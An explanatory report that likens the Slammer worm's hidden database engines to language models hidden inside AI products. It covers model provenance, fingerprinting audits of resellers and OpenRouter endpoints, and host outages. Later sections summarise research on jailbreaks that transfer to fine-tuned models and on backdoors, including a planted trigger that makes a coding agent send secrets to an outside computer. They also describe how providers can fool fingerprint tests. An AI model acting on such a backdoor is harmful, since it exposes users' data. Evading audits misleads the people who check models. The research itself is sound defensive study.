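South Korea had the most extensive outage. Krebs reported that it lost almost all internet service, and CyberWarfare Cyberguerre says the outage lasted half a day. According to Panko, the disruption greatly restricted trading on the stock exchange and contributed to a 2.7 percent fall in the market index. Insurance officials expected to pay $860,000 for damage.

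About 12 percent of the infected addresses that Moore and colleagues recorded were in South Korea, so some of the harmful traffic came from within the country. But a household could lose its connection without having an infected computer. Panko also reports that internet service suffered badly in Japan and Taiwan, and that China cut most of its connections to the outside world.

### Other reported outages

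Countrywide Financial, the largest US home mortgage company, had trouble for longer than most. Its website was closed for most of Monday 27 January, and a spokesman expected the company to finish repairing its computers and checking their security early on Tuesday. The repairs suggest an infection, but CBS News does not report which database engine was involved. American Express customers could not reach its website during parts of the weekend, which congestion or an infection could have caused.

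Some large Canadian banks also had trouble with cash machines. Eric Byres, a researcher at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, told Fisher that large numbers of cash machines and shop payment terminals in Vancouver stopped working for a couple of hours from 11 a.m. on Saturday. That was more than 13 hours after the outbreak began and well after worldwide traffic had peaked, so the cause may have been in the banks' own networks.

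The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* had to delay the first edition of its Sunday newspaper. The Associated Press and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had publishing problems too. Krebs also reported delays of more than 45 times the normal level at US government websites, including those of the Departments of Agriculture and Commerce. A website-monitoring company measured these delays, which could have come from either infected servers or congested routes to healthy ones.

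InternetNews' *Internet Recovering From Slammer Attack* mentions that telephone service failed in Finland but gives no cause. Panko says that Borders.co.uk and other shopping websites in Britain had poor service, and repeats an unconfirmed report that Hewlett-Packard sent some staff home on Monday. According to CBS News, a later report by the North American Electric Reliability Council found that Slammer had blocked commands that operated some power utilities, although the lights stayed on. The description suggests that communication lines were congested, but CBS News does not explain how the worm blocked the commands.

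### Sorting the cases

In the table, "known server left unpatched" means that the evidence points to a server the owner was responsible for maintaining, including cases where a patch may have failed. "Hidden engine" means an MSDE engine that the owner's patching had missed, whether or not the owner knew about it. Beth Israel is the only case where the accounts come close to establishing that the owner didn't know, and even there the researchers might have known.

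Bank of America and Davis-Besse do not fit the popular account, and there is not enough evidence to say whether Continental and the 911 centre do. The table contains few hidden engines, but they were not necessarily rare among infected machines, because journalists mostly reported outages that the public noticed. They could easily have missed other infections like Fleet's, which did not affect customers.

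| Organisation | What failed | How long | Did the owner know it ran the engine? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Internal network | Not disclosed | Yes | Known server left unpatched |
| Hally's company | SQL servers for a customer application | Not stated | Yes | Known server left unpatched |
| Bank of America | Most cash machines, online banking, call centres | Most of Saturday | Yes | Probably known server left unpatched; congestion may have contributed |
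| Davis-Besse | Safety display and process computer | 4 hours 50 minutes; 6 hours 9 minutes | Probably; unaware of the patch | Probably known server left unpatched |
| Beth Israel Deaconess | Hospital network and patient systems | About 6 hours | Yes for servers; apparently not for desktop computers | Hidden engine |
| First Data | Not specified | Not stated | Yes by 27 January; earlier knowledge unclear | Hidden engine, on the company's account |
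| FleetBank | Small parts of the internal network | Not stated | Not stated | Hidden engine |
| CUNA Network Services | Credit unions' websites | About 10 hours | Yes, and had installed the patches | Traffic from elsewhere |
| South Korean internet users | Internet connections | About half a day | Most needed no engine to be affected | Traffic from elsewhere |
| Root name servers | Five of 13 servers | Not stated | No evidence that they ran it | Traffic from elsewhere |
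| Bank One | Online access to credit card accounts | Part of Saturday | Yes, and had installed the patches | Cause not established; possibly First Data |
| JPMorgan Chase | Internal network and e-mail | Not stated | Not stated for the laptop | Cause not established; reportedly an infected laptop |
| Continental Airlines | Ticketing, kiosks and website | Until mid-afternoon Saturday; website most of Sunday | Not stated | Cause not established |
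| 911 centre near Seattle | Dispatchers' computer systems | Hours | Not stated | Cause not established |
| Countrywide Financial | Website and internal systems | Into Monday, with repairs expected by early Tuesday | Not stated | Cause not established; probably an infection |
| American Express | Website | Parts of the weekend | Not stated | Cause not established |
| Canadian banks | Cash machines; payment terminals in Vancouver | A couple of hours in Vancouver | Not stated | Cause not established |
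| US newspapers and the Associated Press | Publishing systems | Not stated | Not stated | Cause not established |
| US government departments | Websites | Not stated | Not stated | Cause not established |
| Finnish telephone service | Telephone calls | Not stated | Not stated | Cause not established |
| British shopping websites | Online service | Not stated | Not stated | Cause not established |
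| North American power utilities | Some operating commands | Not stated | Not stated | Cause not established; possibly traffic |

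## How an AI model comes to be hidden in a product, and how it can be identified

In 2003, owners who suspected that a product contained MSDE 2000 could search their computers for the engine's program file. Language models are usually harder to find inside AI products, and how hard depends on how the model got there. A product maker can pass its customers' requests to a model that another company hosts. It can build on an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run. It can also train its own model on text that another company's model wrote or selected.

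A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large amount of text, then adapt it with further training, often called fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights can run the model or train it further, while everyone else can only send it text and read its replies.

### A hosted model under another brand

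Programs usually reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. An endpoint is the address where a provider serves a particular model. When a customer types a question into an AI assistant, the assistant typically adds the product maker's instructions, known as a system prompt, and sends everything to an endpoint. It then shows the model's answer under its own name.

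The customer has no copy of the model to search for. If the assistant runs on the product maker's servers, those servers also send the request to the model's host, so the customer cannot observe it. Parikh (2026) points out in *Forty Questions* that even a programmer who calls an endpoint directly sees neither the weights nor how the provider runs them. The provider can add a system prompt, store the weights less precisely to save memory, or switch off reasoning, the working that some models write out before they answer. Any of these can change the answers even though the weights come from the same model.

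### An open-weight model inside a product

The closest parallel to MSDE is a product that installs an open-weight model on the owner's computer, where the owner could search for it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, so the file would be conspicuous on most office computers. But a product maker can give the file any name, and its size doesn't show whose model it is. An expert might be able to tell from the weights. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) cites several methods for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights.

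A product maker can also run an open-weight model on a server, so the product's owner has no model file to find. Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, did this with its Composer 2 model. When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn discovered the connection within hours by sending the Cursor program's traffic through a proxy, which passes requests on and lets the user read them. One request contained the Kimi model's identifier. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees who had examined the model. Fynn and the employees may both have investigated it, but VentureBeat's account is easier to check because it names the developer and explains the method.

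Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, said, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog," and promised to correct this for the next model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership, through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others.

Cursor's Lee Robinson played down how much of the model came from Kimi. According to eWeek, he said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model. The Decoder reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, but it includes fine-tuning in the other three quarters. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so eWeek's version is more plausible.

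Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued Kimi's pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This additional training was substantial, but the share of computing used for it does not measure how much of Composer 2's behaviour comes from Kimi.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor also built the next version, Composer 2.5, from Kimi's open weights. The article lists the data Cursor used for the additional training as undisclosed.

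Fynn's method worked because the program on the customer's computer sent out Kimi's identifier. If it had sent a Cursor name, and a server had translated that name into Kimi's, the proxy would have shown only the Cursor name. Customers of such a product would have to rely on the product maker or try to recognise the model from its answers.

### Models that help to train other models

A product whose model was trained on another model's output is the case least like a product containing MSDE. The earlier model may have produced that output months before the product goes on sale, and the product need not contain the earlier model or send it requests. When it does neither, there is no file of the earlier model to find and no traffic to intercept, and repairing the earlier model would not repair the later one.

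Developers now use models at many stages of training other models. One model may write practice questions and another may answer them. Others convert scanned pages into text, discard poor material or judge which of two answers is better. Still other models may have helped produce the training data for each of these.

Adhikesaven and colleagues traced these connections for four releases with unusually full public documentation: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Nemotron 3 Super from the chip company NVIDIA, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

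For this they used their own system, ModSleuth, which runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It works in these steps:

1. It collects a model's official documents, including technical reports, descriptions of datasets, and program code.
2. It lists every model and dataset they mention and works out which names refer to the same thing. "Olmo 3 32B", for example, can mean several versions, so ModSleuth records only as much detail as the document supports.
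3. It records each dependency together with the passage that supports it, and flags cases where documents disagree.
4. It repeats the search for each model and dataset it has found.

The researchers counted a dependency as direct if it affected a model's training or weights. They called it indirect if it only influenced the developers' decisions, as when the developers used another model to evaluate their own. They left out ordinary comparisons and citations. The researchers wanted to evaluate ModSleuth by comparing its results with lists compiled by hand, but they worked for many hours on a single model and could not produce a reasonably complete list. Instead, they had an AI model read the pages that ModSleuth cited, and counted only the dependencies that the AI model could verify.

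ModSleuth found 1,060 verified dependencies: 613 for Nemotron 3, 305 for Olmo 3, 98 for SmolLM3 and 44 for DR Tulu. The best general-purpose AI system given the same task found 314. ModSleuth's total rose to 1,654 when the researchers added connections it had discovered while investigating other models.

In this larger set, 75 to 82 percent of each release's dependencies came from outside the organisation that made the release. Olmo 3, for instance, had 103 dependencies on models, and 90 of them came from outside Ai2. Some chains of dependencies were eight steps long.

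However, the totals are not counts of hidden models. Of the 1,654 dependencies, 813 were training datasets, and another 350 concerned generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data. A model took its weights from another model in only 28 cases, as Composer 2 did from Kimi. Someone who looked only for copied weights would therefore miss most of the ways one model had influenced another.

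The chains show how a reader could miss them. DR Tulu's main paper says that OpenAI models generated its training data. But an appendix mentions additional data from an Ai2 system called ScholarQA, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. SmolLM3's documentation names FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. FineMath's makers selected the pages with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, which they had trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3. SmolLM3's own description does not mention Llama.

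These links vary in importance. Claude apparently wrote material that DR Tulu was trained on, while Llama only influenced which web pages SmolLM3's developers kept. ModSleuth records the kind of each link but not how strongly it affected the finished model.

Some developers did keep track of their dependencies on other models. Ai2 removed the samples that Llama models had touched from one of the datasets it used for Olmo 3, and it rebuilt other datasets with a different company's model. But according to Adhikesaven and colleagues, developers had not known about some of the dependencies that ModSleuth found, whereas a product maker in 2003 knew that it had put MSDE in its installer.

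The true number of dependencies is probably higher, because ModSleuth can find only what somebody has published. The four releases are also among the best documented, and the same search would find far fewer dependencies for a model whose developer publishes little, even if it had just as many. Claude models both found and checked the dependencies, so the checks may repeat some of the search's errors.

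### LLMmap and the resellers

Model fingerprinting means identifying a model from its answers or other outward behaviour. Pasquini and two colleagues published an early method, LLMmap, in 2025. It sends eight specially written queries to a model, and a trained program then compares the answers with those of known models. LLMmap correctly identified more than 95 percent of 42 model versions.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used LLMmap to test resellers they call shadow APIs. These companies and individuals sell access to well-known models, including in countries where the developers don't offer it, and don't document where their answers come from. The researchers excluded open intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers and shows which one it used.

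To find the resellers, Zhang and colleagues started with 2,113 papers with published code from two research conferences. Ninety-two of the projects used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. They then searched other published code for the shadow APIs' addresses and eventually found 17 services in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

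The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular services, or 24 endpoints. LLMmap matched the answers from 11 of them (45.83 percent) to a model other than the one advertised. It identified the advertised model at three more, but the answers there were unusually far from those of the official version.

Four of the 11 failures matched another developer's model. For example, the model one service sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini resembled the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. The other seven matched a different model from the same developer, though not always a worse one. Two services that sold Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to supply the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one of them charged about seven times the official price.

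LLMmap's errors cannot explain so many failures. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on endpoints they had set up themselves, it missed 5 percent of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the endpoints that served the advertised model. At that rate, testing 24 such endpoints would produce about one false alarm.

LLMmap may still have misidentified the substitute in some cases. It matched the models that two services offered as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet those models scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test, which is surprisingly good for a model of GLM-4-9B's size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can sometimes perform about as well as the model it replaces. But it is at least as likely that the services ran some other model, or GPT-5 with different settings, and that GLM-4-9B was only the closest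 match.

A service can pass the fingerprint test and still perform worse than the official model. All three services matched the fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on average they answered only about 37 percent of medical examination questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for the official version. The researchers suspect that the services had switched off or sharply limited the model's reasoning to save money.

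Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers, because a warning could have changed how the endpoints behaved. Their paper therefore lacks the resellers' account, and they do not claim to have proved that anyone intended to deceive. They tested only three of the 17 services, between September and December 2025, so the 45.83 percent figure is not an estimate for all resellers.

A product maker that buys from such a reseller might tell its customers in good faith that they are using GPT-5 when they are not. Customers who want to know which model they are using may therefore need a way to test the product maker's answer.

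### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Parikh's method asks a model to reply in one word to prompts such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet". Most models give similar answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. For example, one model may keep answering "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, where most answer "lavender".

Parikh first built a profile of each of 94 models. He asked each model 96 questions, eight times per question, without a system prompt, and counted the answers. Before he counted them, a program removed differences in capital letters, spelling and plurals, so that "Roses" and "rose" became the same answer.

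To identify an unknown model, he puts the same questions to it and calculates how likely each known model would have been to give the answers he receives. For each model, the score is

score = sum of log [ (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 · V) ]

over all the answers. Here *n* is how often the known model gave that answer to that question, *N* is how often Parikh asked it the question, and *V* is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. The model with the highest score is the match.

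As an invented example, suppose the models gave 19 different answers to "Name a smell", so *V* is 20. Model A answered "petrichor" six times out of eight, and model B never did. If the unknown model answers "petrichor", the fraction in the formula is 6.1/10, or 0.61, for A and 0.1/10, or 0.01, for B. This one answer makes A 61 times more likely than B.

If the next answer is one that A gave twice and B gave five times, and *V* is again 20, the fractions are 0.21 and 0.51. Adding the logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the fractions, so A is still about 25 times more likely than B after both answers. The 0.1 in the formula keeps one unexpected answer from ruling a model out.

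Parikh tested the method by setting aside two of each model's eight answers to every question and building the profiles from the other six. He then tried to identify the models from the answers he had set aside. Guessing would have been right 1.1 percent of the time.

| Number of questions | Correct with one answer each | Correct with two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
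| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Much of the method's accuracy comes from counting rare answers. On a slightly smaller set of questions, it was right 92 percent of the time with 40 answers, but 76 percent when Parikh used only each model's most common answer.

These tests were relatively easy because the answers came from the same sessions as the profiles, so Parikh also tested ten models through another provider, DeepInfra. The models had random code names, and he recorded his conclusions before checking them. He identified all ten with the full set of questions and eight with the best 20. Ten models are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and some of the original profiles may have included answers from DeepInfra.

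### The OpenRouter audit

Several companies often offer the same open-weight model through OpenRouter, sometimes at very different prices. Parikh used his method to check whether the companies served the models they claimed to. He asked all 96 questions four times at each endpoint and was able to score 96 endpoints, which were listed as serving 13 models. The audit took almost 37,000 requests and cost $7.20.

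At 92 of the 96 endpoints, the answers were closest to those of the claimed model. That is a much better result than Zhang and colleagues found for the resellers, but the two audits covered different markets. OpenRouter discloses its providers, and the models in Parikh's audit were free to copy, whereas most of those Zhang and colleagues tested were proprietary.

The four exceptions did not all turn out to be substitutions:

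| Claimed model | Closest match in the audit | Rank of the claimed model among 94 | Parikh's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | A different developer's model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Probably the claimed model with reasoning switched off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

When Parikh switched off reasoning at four other providers of Kimi K2.5, three also gave answers closest to Kimi K2, and the fourth did not return usable answers. In the Mistral case, the endpoint was Mistral's own, and the company may have supplied a newer release under the older name or added text that changed the answers.

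#### The disputed endpoint

The Llama 4 Maverick endpoint is the clearest case of substitution. Besides comparing one-word answers, Parikh asked the endpoint for its name and developer. In two of three attempts, it answered that it was Gemma 4, developed by Google DeepMind. The same model from two other providers answered that it was Llama, developed by Meta, every time.

A model's output about its own identity is weak evidence, but the billed token counts supported the same conclusion. Models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. Tokenizers, the programs that divide the text, differ between model families, so the same sentence can have different token counts. OpenRouter billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three messages to the disputed endpoint. The same messages came to identical counts with Gemma 4 31B at its own providers, but to 15,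 40 and 21 with Llama 4 Maverick.

On 14 October 2026, Parikh reported the finding to OpenRouter and to the provider, which he does not name in the paper. The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official release of Llama 4 Maverick with less precise weights, but did not address the token counts. The next day OpenRouter reproduced those counts, and by 20 October the endpoint was no longer listed.

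The provider's reply is not convincing. Storing a model's weights less precisely can change its answers, but that does not explain why the token counts match Gemma's. But removing the endpoint was not an admission, and Parikh's findings do not show whether the provider substituted the model deliberately or connected the wrong one by mistake.

Customers could have used this endpoint without choosing it. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick without specifying a provider, and OpenRouter billed four of them at the disputed endpoint's token counts.

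### A four-stage check for anonymous models

Some developers release a model under a code name and ask people to try it, without revealing who made it. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) proposes a method for identifying such models mostly from their technical settings and token counts, with their answers as a final check.

In stage 0 of Xi's method, the investigator uses archived web pages to find what the provider said about the model at launch, such as how much text it could accept and whether it could process images. In stage 1, the investigator looks for models with the same settings in the provider's current catalogue. Stage 2 compares token counts, and stage 3 examines the model's behaviour, including its answers about recent events, its error messages and its handling of images or sound.

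Xi tried this on Ox Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. Other people had made about 300 attempts to get it to identify itself, but had received no credible answer. Of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, only six had the same maximum input and output lengths as Ox Alpha, and other settings pointed to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

The token comparison supported this. An anonymous model may have a hidden system prompt, which adds the same number of tokens to the count for every message. If two models share a tokenizer, the difference between their counts should therefore not depend on the message's length. Ox Alpha's count was always 75 tokens higher than GLM-5.3's.

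This test needs longer texts, because on short questions three unrelated models also showed a constant or nearly constant difference from Ox Alpha. On longer texts the difference varied, by as many as nine tokens for one of them, so Xi could rule them out.

On 26 August, Zhipu revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi's measurements from three days earlier had pointed to the right developer and generation, but he had not predicted the Flash version. Token counts could not have shown which version it was, because related models often share a tokenizer. The older GLM-5.2 also differed from Ox Alpha by exactly 75 tokens.

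Ox Alpha is the only case in which Xi tested the whole method before learning the answer. He kept dated measurements but had not published a dated prediction, and other investigators had also connected Ox Alpha with GLM. He also checked ten earlier anonymous releases, but only to see whether their published settings matched those of the models they turned out to be. That check tested only one source of evidence, so it does not show how accurate the method is overall.

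Xi also treats "cannot attribute" as a valid result. He declined to name the model behind a release called Aurora because too many models shared its settings. He linked Big Pickle, which had been anonymous for more than eight months, only tentatively to two GLM versions. The service hosting it did not give him usable token counts, so he could not complete the last two stages.

Parikh's method lets an auditor easily check many endpoints against models whose answers the auditor has already collected. Xi's method needs no such collection and can work on a model that its maker has instructed to hide its name, but the investigator needs access to settings and token counts. Customers who use an AI model through a finished product will often have neither, though they may still be able to try questions like Parikh's, such as asking it to name a smell.

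Xi argues that LLMmap is poorly suited to identifying recent anonymous models. Its published version was trained on 52 models from before July 2024, very few of them Chinese. When he sent its eight queries to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash three times each, the answers varied so much that he could not tell the two models apart. But he did not first add the new models to LLMmap's collection, although Zhang and colleagues had added the models they tested. His comparison is therefore better evidence that the collection should be kept up to date than that LLMmap itself is unsuitable.

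### What can defeat a fingerprint

Fine-tuning can make it harder to identify the model under a product, because it can change the model's answers. A heavily retrained model such as Composer 2 might no longer resemble its base. Parikh did not test how much further training would make his method fail. Zhang and colleagues add that it is impossible to tell from answers alone whether a substitute is a fine-tuned model, a less precise copy or a different version.

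A close match does not prove that one model was built from another either. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, presents Palmyra X5 as a model it developed itself and has never said whether it started from another company's model. In Parikh's tests, the answers of Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were closer to each other than to those of any other model tested. An earlier study by Bruckner also found the two unusually similar. Writer might have built Palmyra X5 on Qwen, but it could also have trained it on Qwen's output or on similar data. Parikh does not report asking Writer about the similarity.

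System prompts make models harder to identify. Parikh asked 14 models 31 questions, each twice, and identified the models 98 percent of the time when they had no system prompt. Accuracy fell to 89 percent with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and to 86 percent with one that gave the models an invented personality called Ava. Asking each question four times raised the last two figures to 94 and 91 percent.

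Commercial products often have much longer instructions than these. OpenRouter billed 1,247 tokens for a one-line question to xAI's Grok 4.7, compared with 12 for the same question to GPT-4o, so someone was adding a long text the user could not see. A product may also refuse questions unrelated to its purpose, which would make it hard to ask about smells and poets. The 92.5 percent is therefore probably too high for a finished product.

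Routing can make a hidden model harder to identify. If a product sends easy questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to a better model, one-word questions may reveal only the cheap one. If it divides requests between them at random, the combined answers may match neither. Parikh's own profiles had this weakness because he built them from whichever providers OpenRouter chose. He estimates that 17 percent of the answers in his Mistral Small 3.2 profile came from the endpoint that later failed the audit. When he rebuilt the profiles with answers from other providers of the same models, all four mismatches remained.

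A provider can also change the model after someone has tested it. In an experiment, Xi showed that repeated token counts could reveal such a switch, at least between models with different tokenizers.

Parikh's method always chooses a model from its collection, so if the real model is missing, it chooses the nearest one. Parikh has not tested a way to make it report no match. This is a serious limitation for products, because a company may use a private model that nobody outside has profiled. In 2003, by contrast, a search for MSDE's program file returned no match if the file was absent.

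A provider who knows about the tests can try to cheat by recognising Parikh's published questions and sending only those to the genuine model, so Parikh suggests that auditors keep some questions secret. It can also forge token counts. Xi simulated a provider that claimed to offer GLM-5.3 but ran a Kimi model and reported false counts. The counts passed his test, and he detected the substitution only because the model identified itself as Kimi when he asked.

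## What a fault or change in a model does to the products built on it

Slammer's packet worked on every vulnerable copy of the database engine that it reached, whether a product maker had put MSDE 2000 inside an accounting program or an antivirus tool, because every copy ran the same code. A language model's behavior varies more from one product to the next. Each product maker writes its own instructions for the model, and some fine-tune it. They can also filter requests and answers, and they decide which tools the model may use, such as a program that sends e-mail or runs commands. These choices can keep a fault in the model from reaching customers or make it worse.

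The number of products affected by a problem in a model depends on the kind of problem. An attacker may exploit a weakness in the model, its host may stop supplying it, or its developer may change how it answers.

### Jailbreaks that carry over to fine-tuned models

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks prepared on a public model also work on private models built from it. The researchers fine-tuned eight small open-weight models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, each on five ordinary datasets for purposes such as mathematics and programming. They prepared the jailbreaks using the public model and other versions of it, without access to the version they were attacking.

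With 100 harmful requests, the attacks succeeded on average 63 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the public model. They usually worked best on versions of the model used to prepare them. But attacks prepared on an unrelated model often succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, so a product maker could not count on avoiding the weakness by choosing a different base model.

Safety instructions added by the product maker lowered the jailbreak success rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points on the four base models where Tan and colleagues tested defences. Fine-tuning on examples of refusals lowered it by 3 to 20 points. The researchers' own defence, which secretly rearranges the public model's weights before fine-tuning without changing its answers, did better and brought the rate down to between 18 and 31 percent. Other researchers should check this result, because the rearranged model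 is exactly as easy to jailbreak as the public one until fine-tuning begins.

These models had 7 to 13 billion weights and are old by the standards of 2026. None of them ran inside a commercial product, and the defences did not include a filter that checks the model's answers. The rates show that fine-tuning alone does not remove the weakness, but they do not measure how likely an attack is to succeed against a finished product.

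Fine-tuning can add weaknesses. *Accidental Vulnerability* reports that models fine-tuned on specialised data, such as text about cybersecurity, became easier to attack than the original, while their general abilities stayed about the same. A product maker that tested only those abilities could miss the new weakness.

### Behaviour planted in a base model

Somebody can also train a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, into a model before a product maker obtains it. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen programming models in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). When the trigger appeared in the material the model was working on, the model issued a command to send a file of secrets to an outside computer.

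The researchers then acted as an unsuspecting product maker. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 records of successful programming work, then trained it with reinforcement learning on other programming tasks. All of the training data was clean. Before this training, the backdoor had worked in all 100 test cases. The researchers also tried a backdoor that an attacker had strengthened to survive later training.

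| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning then removed almost none of what remained. With 100 test cases, a change of one or two points could be due to chance, since a measured 7 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 14 percent. Without the trigger, the trained models never issued the command in 100 similar cases, so ordinary use would not have exposed the backdoor.

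The largest model is weak evidence about commercial products because a product maker would probably have noticed its drop in performance and rejected it. The model solved 33.7 percent of a standard set of programming tasks before the researchers planted anything, 6.7 percent afterwards, and 4.7 percent at the end of training. The 7-billion-parameter model is a fairer test because it improved during the clean training, although it still solved only 9 percent of the tasks.

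Zhan and colleagues mention Cursor's Composer 2 as an example of a company further training another company's model, in this case Kimi K2.5. They do not suggest that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, and their experiment left out the further pretraining that Cursor did.

Other experiments found higher rates. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), after researchers fine-tuned the models on thousands of clean examples, planted behaviour still appeared more than 90 percent of the time on one set of tasks and every time on another. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports no drop in the rate when the new task closely resembled the old one. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the rate fell to about 40 percent after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. That model scored 91.55 percent on its new task, compared with 91.68 percent for one built from a clean base, so testing its normal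 work would not have revealed the planted behaviour.

The experiments used different attacks, models and amounts of training, so averaging their rates would be meaningless. Similarity between the new task and the backdoored one cannot explain all the differences in the rates, because Zhan and colleagues also trained their models on the kind of work in which they had planted the backdoor. A product maker therefore cannot assume that its own training has removed a backdoor, or predict how much of one will remain.

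A model's own developer might not know about the backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on web text. They added harmful material, amounting to 0.1 percent of the text, to simulate a developer accidentally collecting what an outsider had posted online. All later training was clean. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of the test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5 percent.

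Allowing 32 tries makes the first figure look more alarming than a single-try rate would. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)^32

This equals 92.7 percent when *p* is only about 8 percent. Still, Hu and colleagues point out that an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success. The rate rose with model size, from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 92.7 percent for the largest, but Zhan and colleagues found no such pattern.

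Microsoft knew about the fault that Slammer used, so it could warn people, but a developer that had unknowingly trained a backdoor into its model could not.

### Filters and permissions

Zhan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both counted an attack as successful when the model produced the harmful command. A product could still block that command. If an agent can send data only to approved addresses, a command to send secrets elsewhere will fail. This protection works even if the product maker does not know about the backdoor, just as a firewall that blocked UDP port 1434 protected owners who did not know about MSDE.

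A fixed rule of this kind protects better than a filter that catches only some attacks. Suppose a planted behaviour appears in 20 percent of attempts and a filter misses half of those, so that one attempt in ten gets through. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 of them has an 88 percent chance of at least one success, whereas a rule that forbids the command would stop all 20.

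Products give a model different permissions, so the same fault can be harmless in a program that only summarises documents and serious in one that runs commands. Slammer's effect varied much less between products containing MSDE, because the worm took over the engine whatever the product used its database for.

### Outages at the model's host

Products that use a hosted model also depend on everything its host needs to answer a request. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 25 July 2026 an incompatible configuration update disrupted an internal service that handled logins and other essential functions. Some users of ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and OpenAI's API got errors from about 1:59 to 2:50 a.m. Pacific time, and again from about 4:24 to 4:58 a.m. The models themselves had no fault. OpenAI named only its own services, but other companies' products reach the models through the API, so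 some of those products presumably failed too.

Cursor's records show the effect inside a named product. Pingoru's *Service Degradation on OpenAI Models* (2026), a copy of an incident report from Cursor's status page, covers a problem on 8 May 2026 that lasted from 12:54 to 14:58 UTC. It affected five parts of Cursor's service:

- the program in which developers write code
- the command-line version
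- Bugbot, which reviews code
- Cloud Agents
- Automations

Cursor classed the incident as minor and attributed it to OpenAI's models, but did not say whether the fault was at OpenAI or in Cursor's connection to it. Cursor also offered models from other companies, so its customers could probably have switched, while customers of a product built on a single model would have had to wait.

Such problems are common. The Next Web (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months, or about 18 a month. The count includes partial failures, such as errors in generating images, so not every incident was a general outage.

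Customers in 2003 depended on Microsoft differently, because a database engine installed on their own computers did not need Microsoft's to answer a query. The worm could therefore flood Microsoft's network without stopping anyone else's database. Bank One is the closer parallel from that weekend, because its trouble may have begun at First Data.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

A host can also decide to stop supplying a product maker. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after the rocket company SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract under which it supplied models to Cursor. It proposed to cut off access on 12 November, giving Cursor 76 days, the longest notice the contract allowed.

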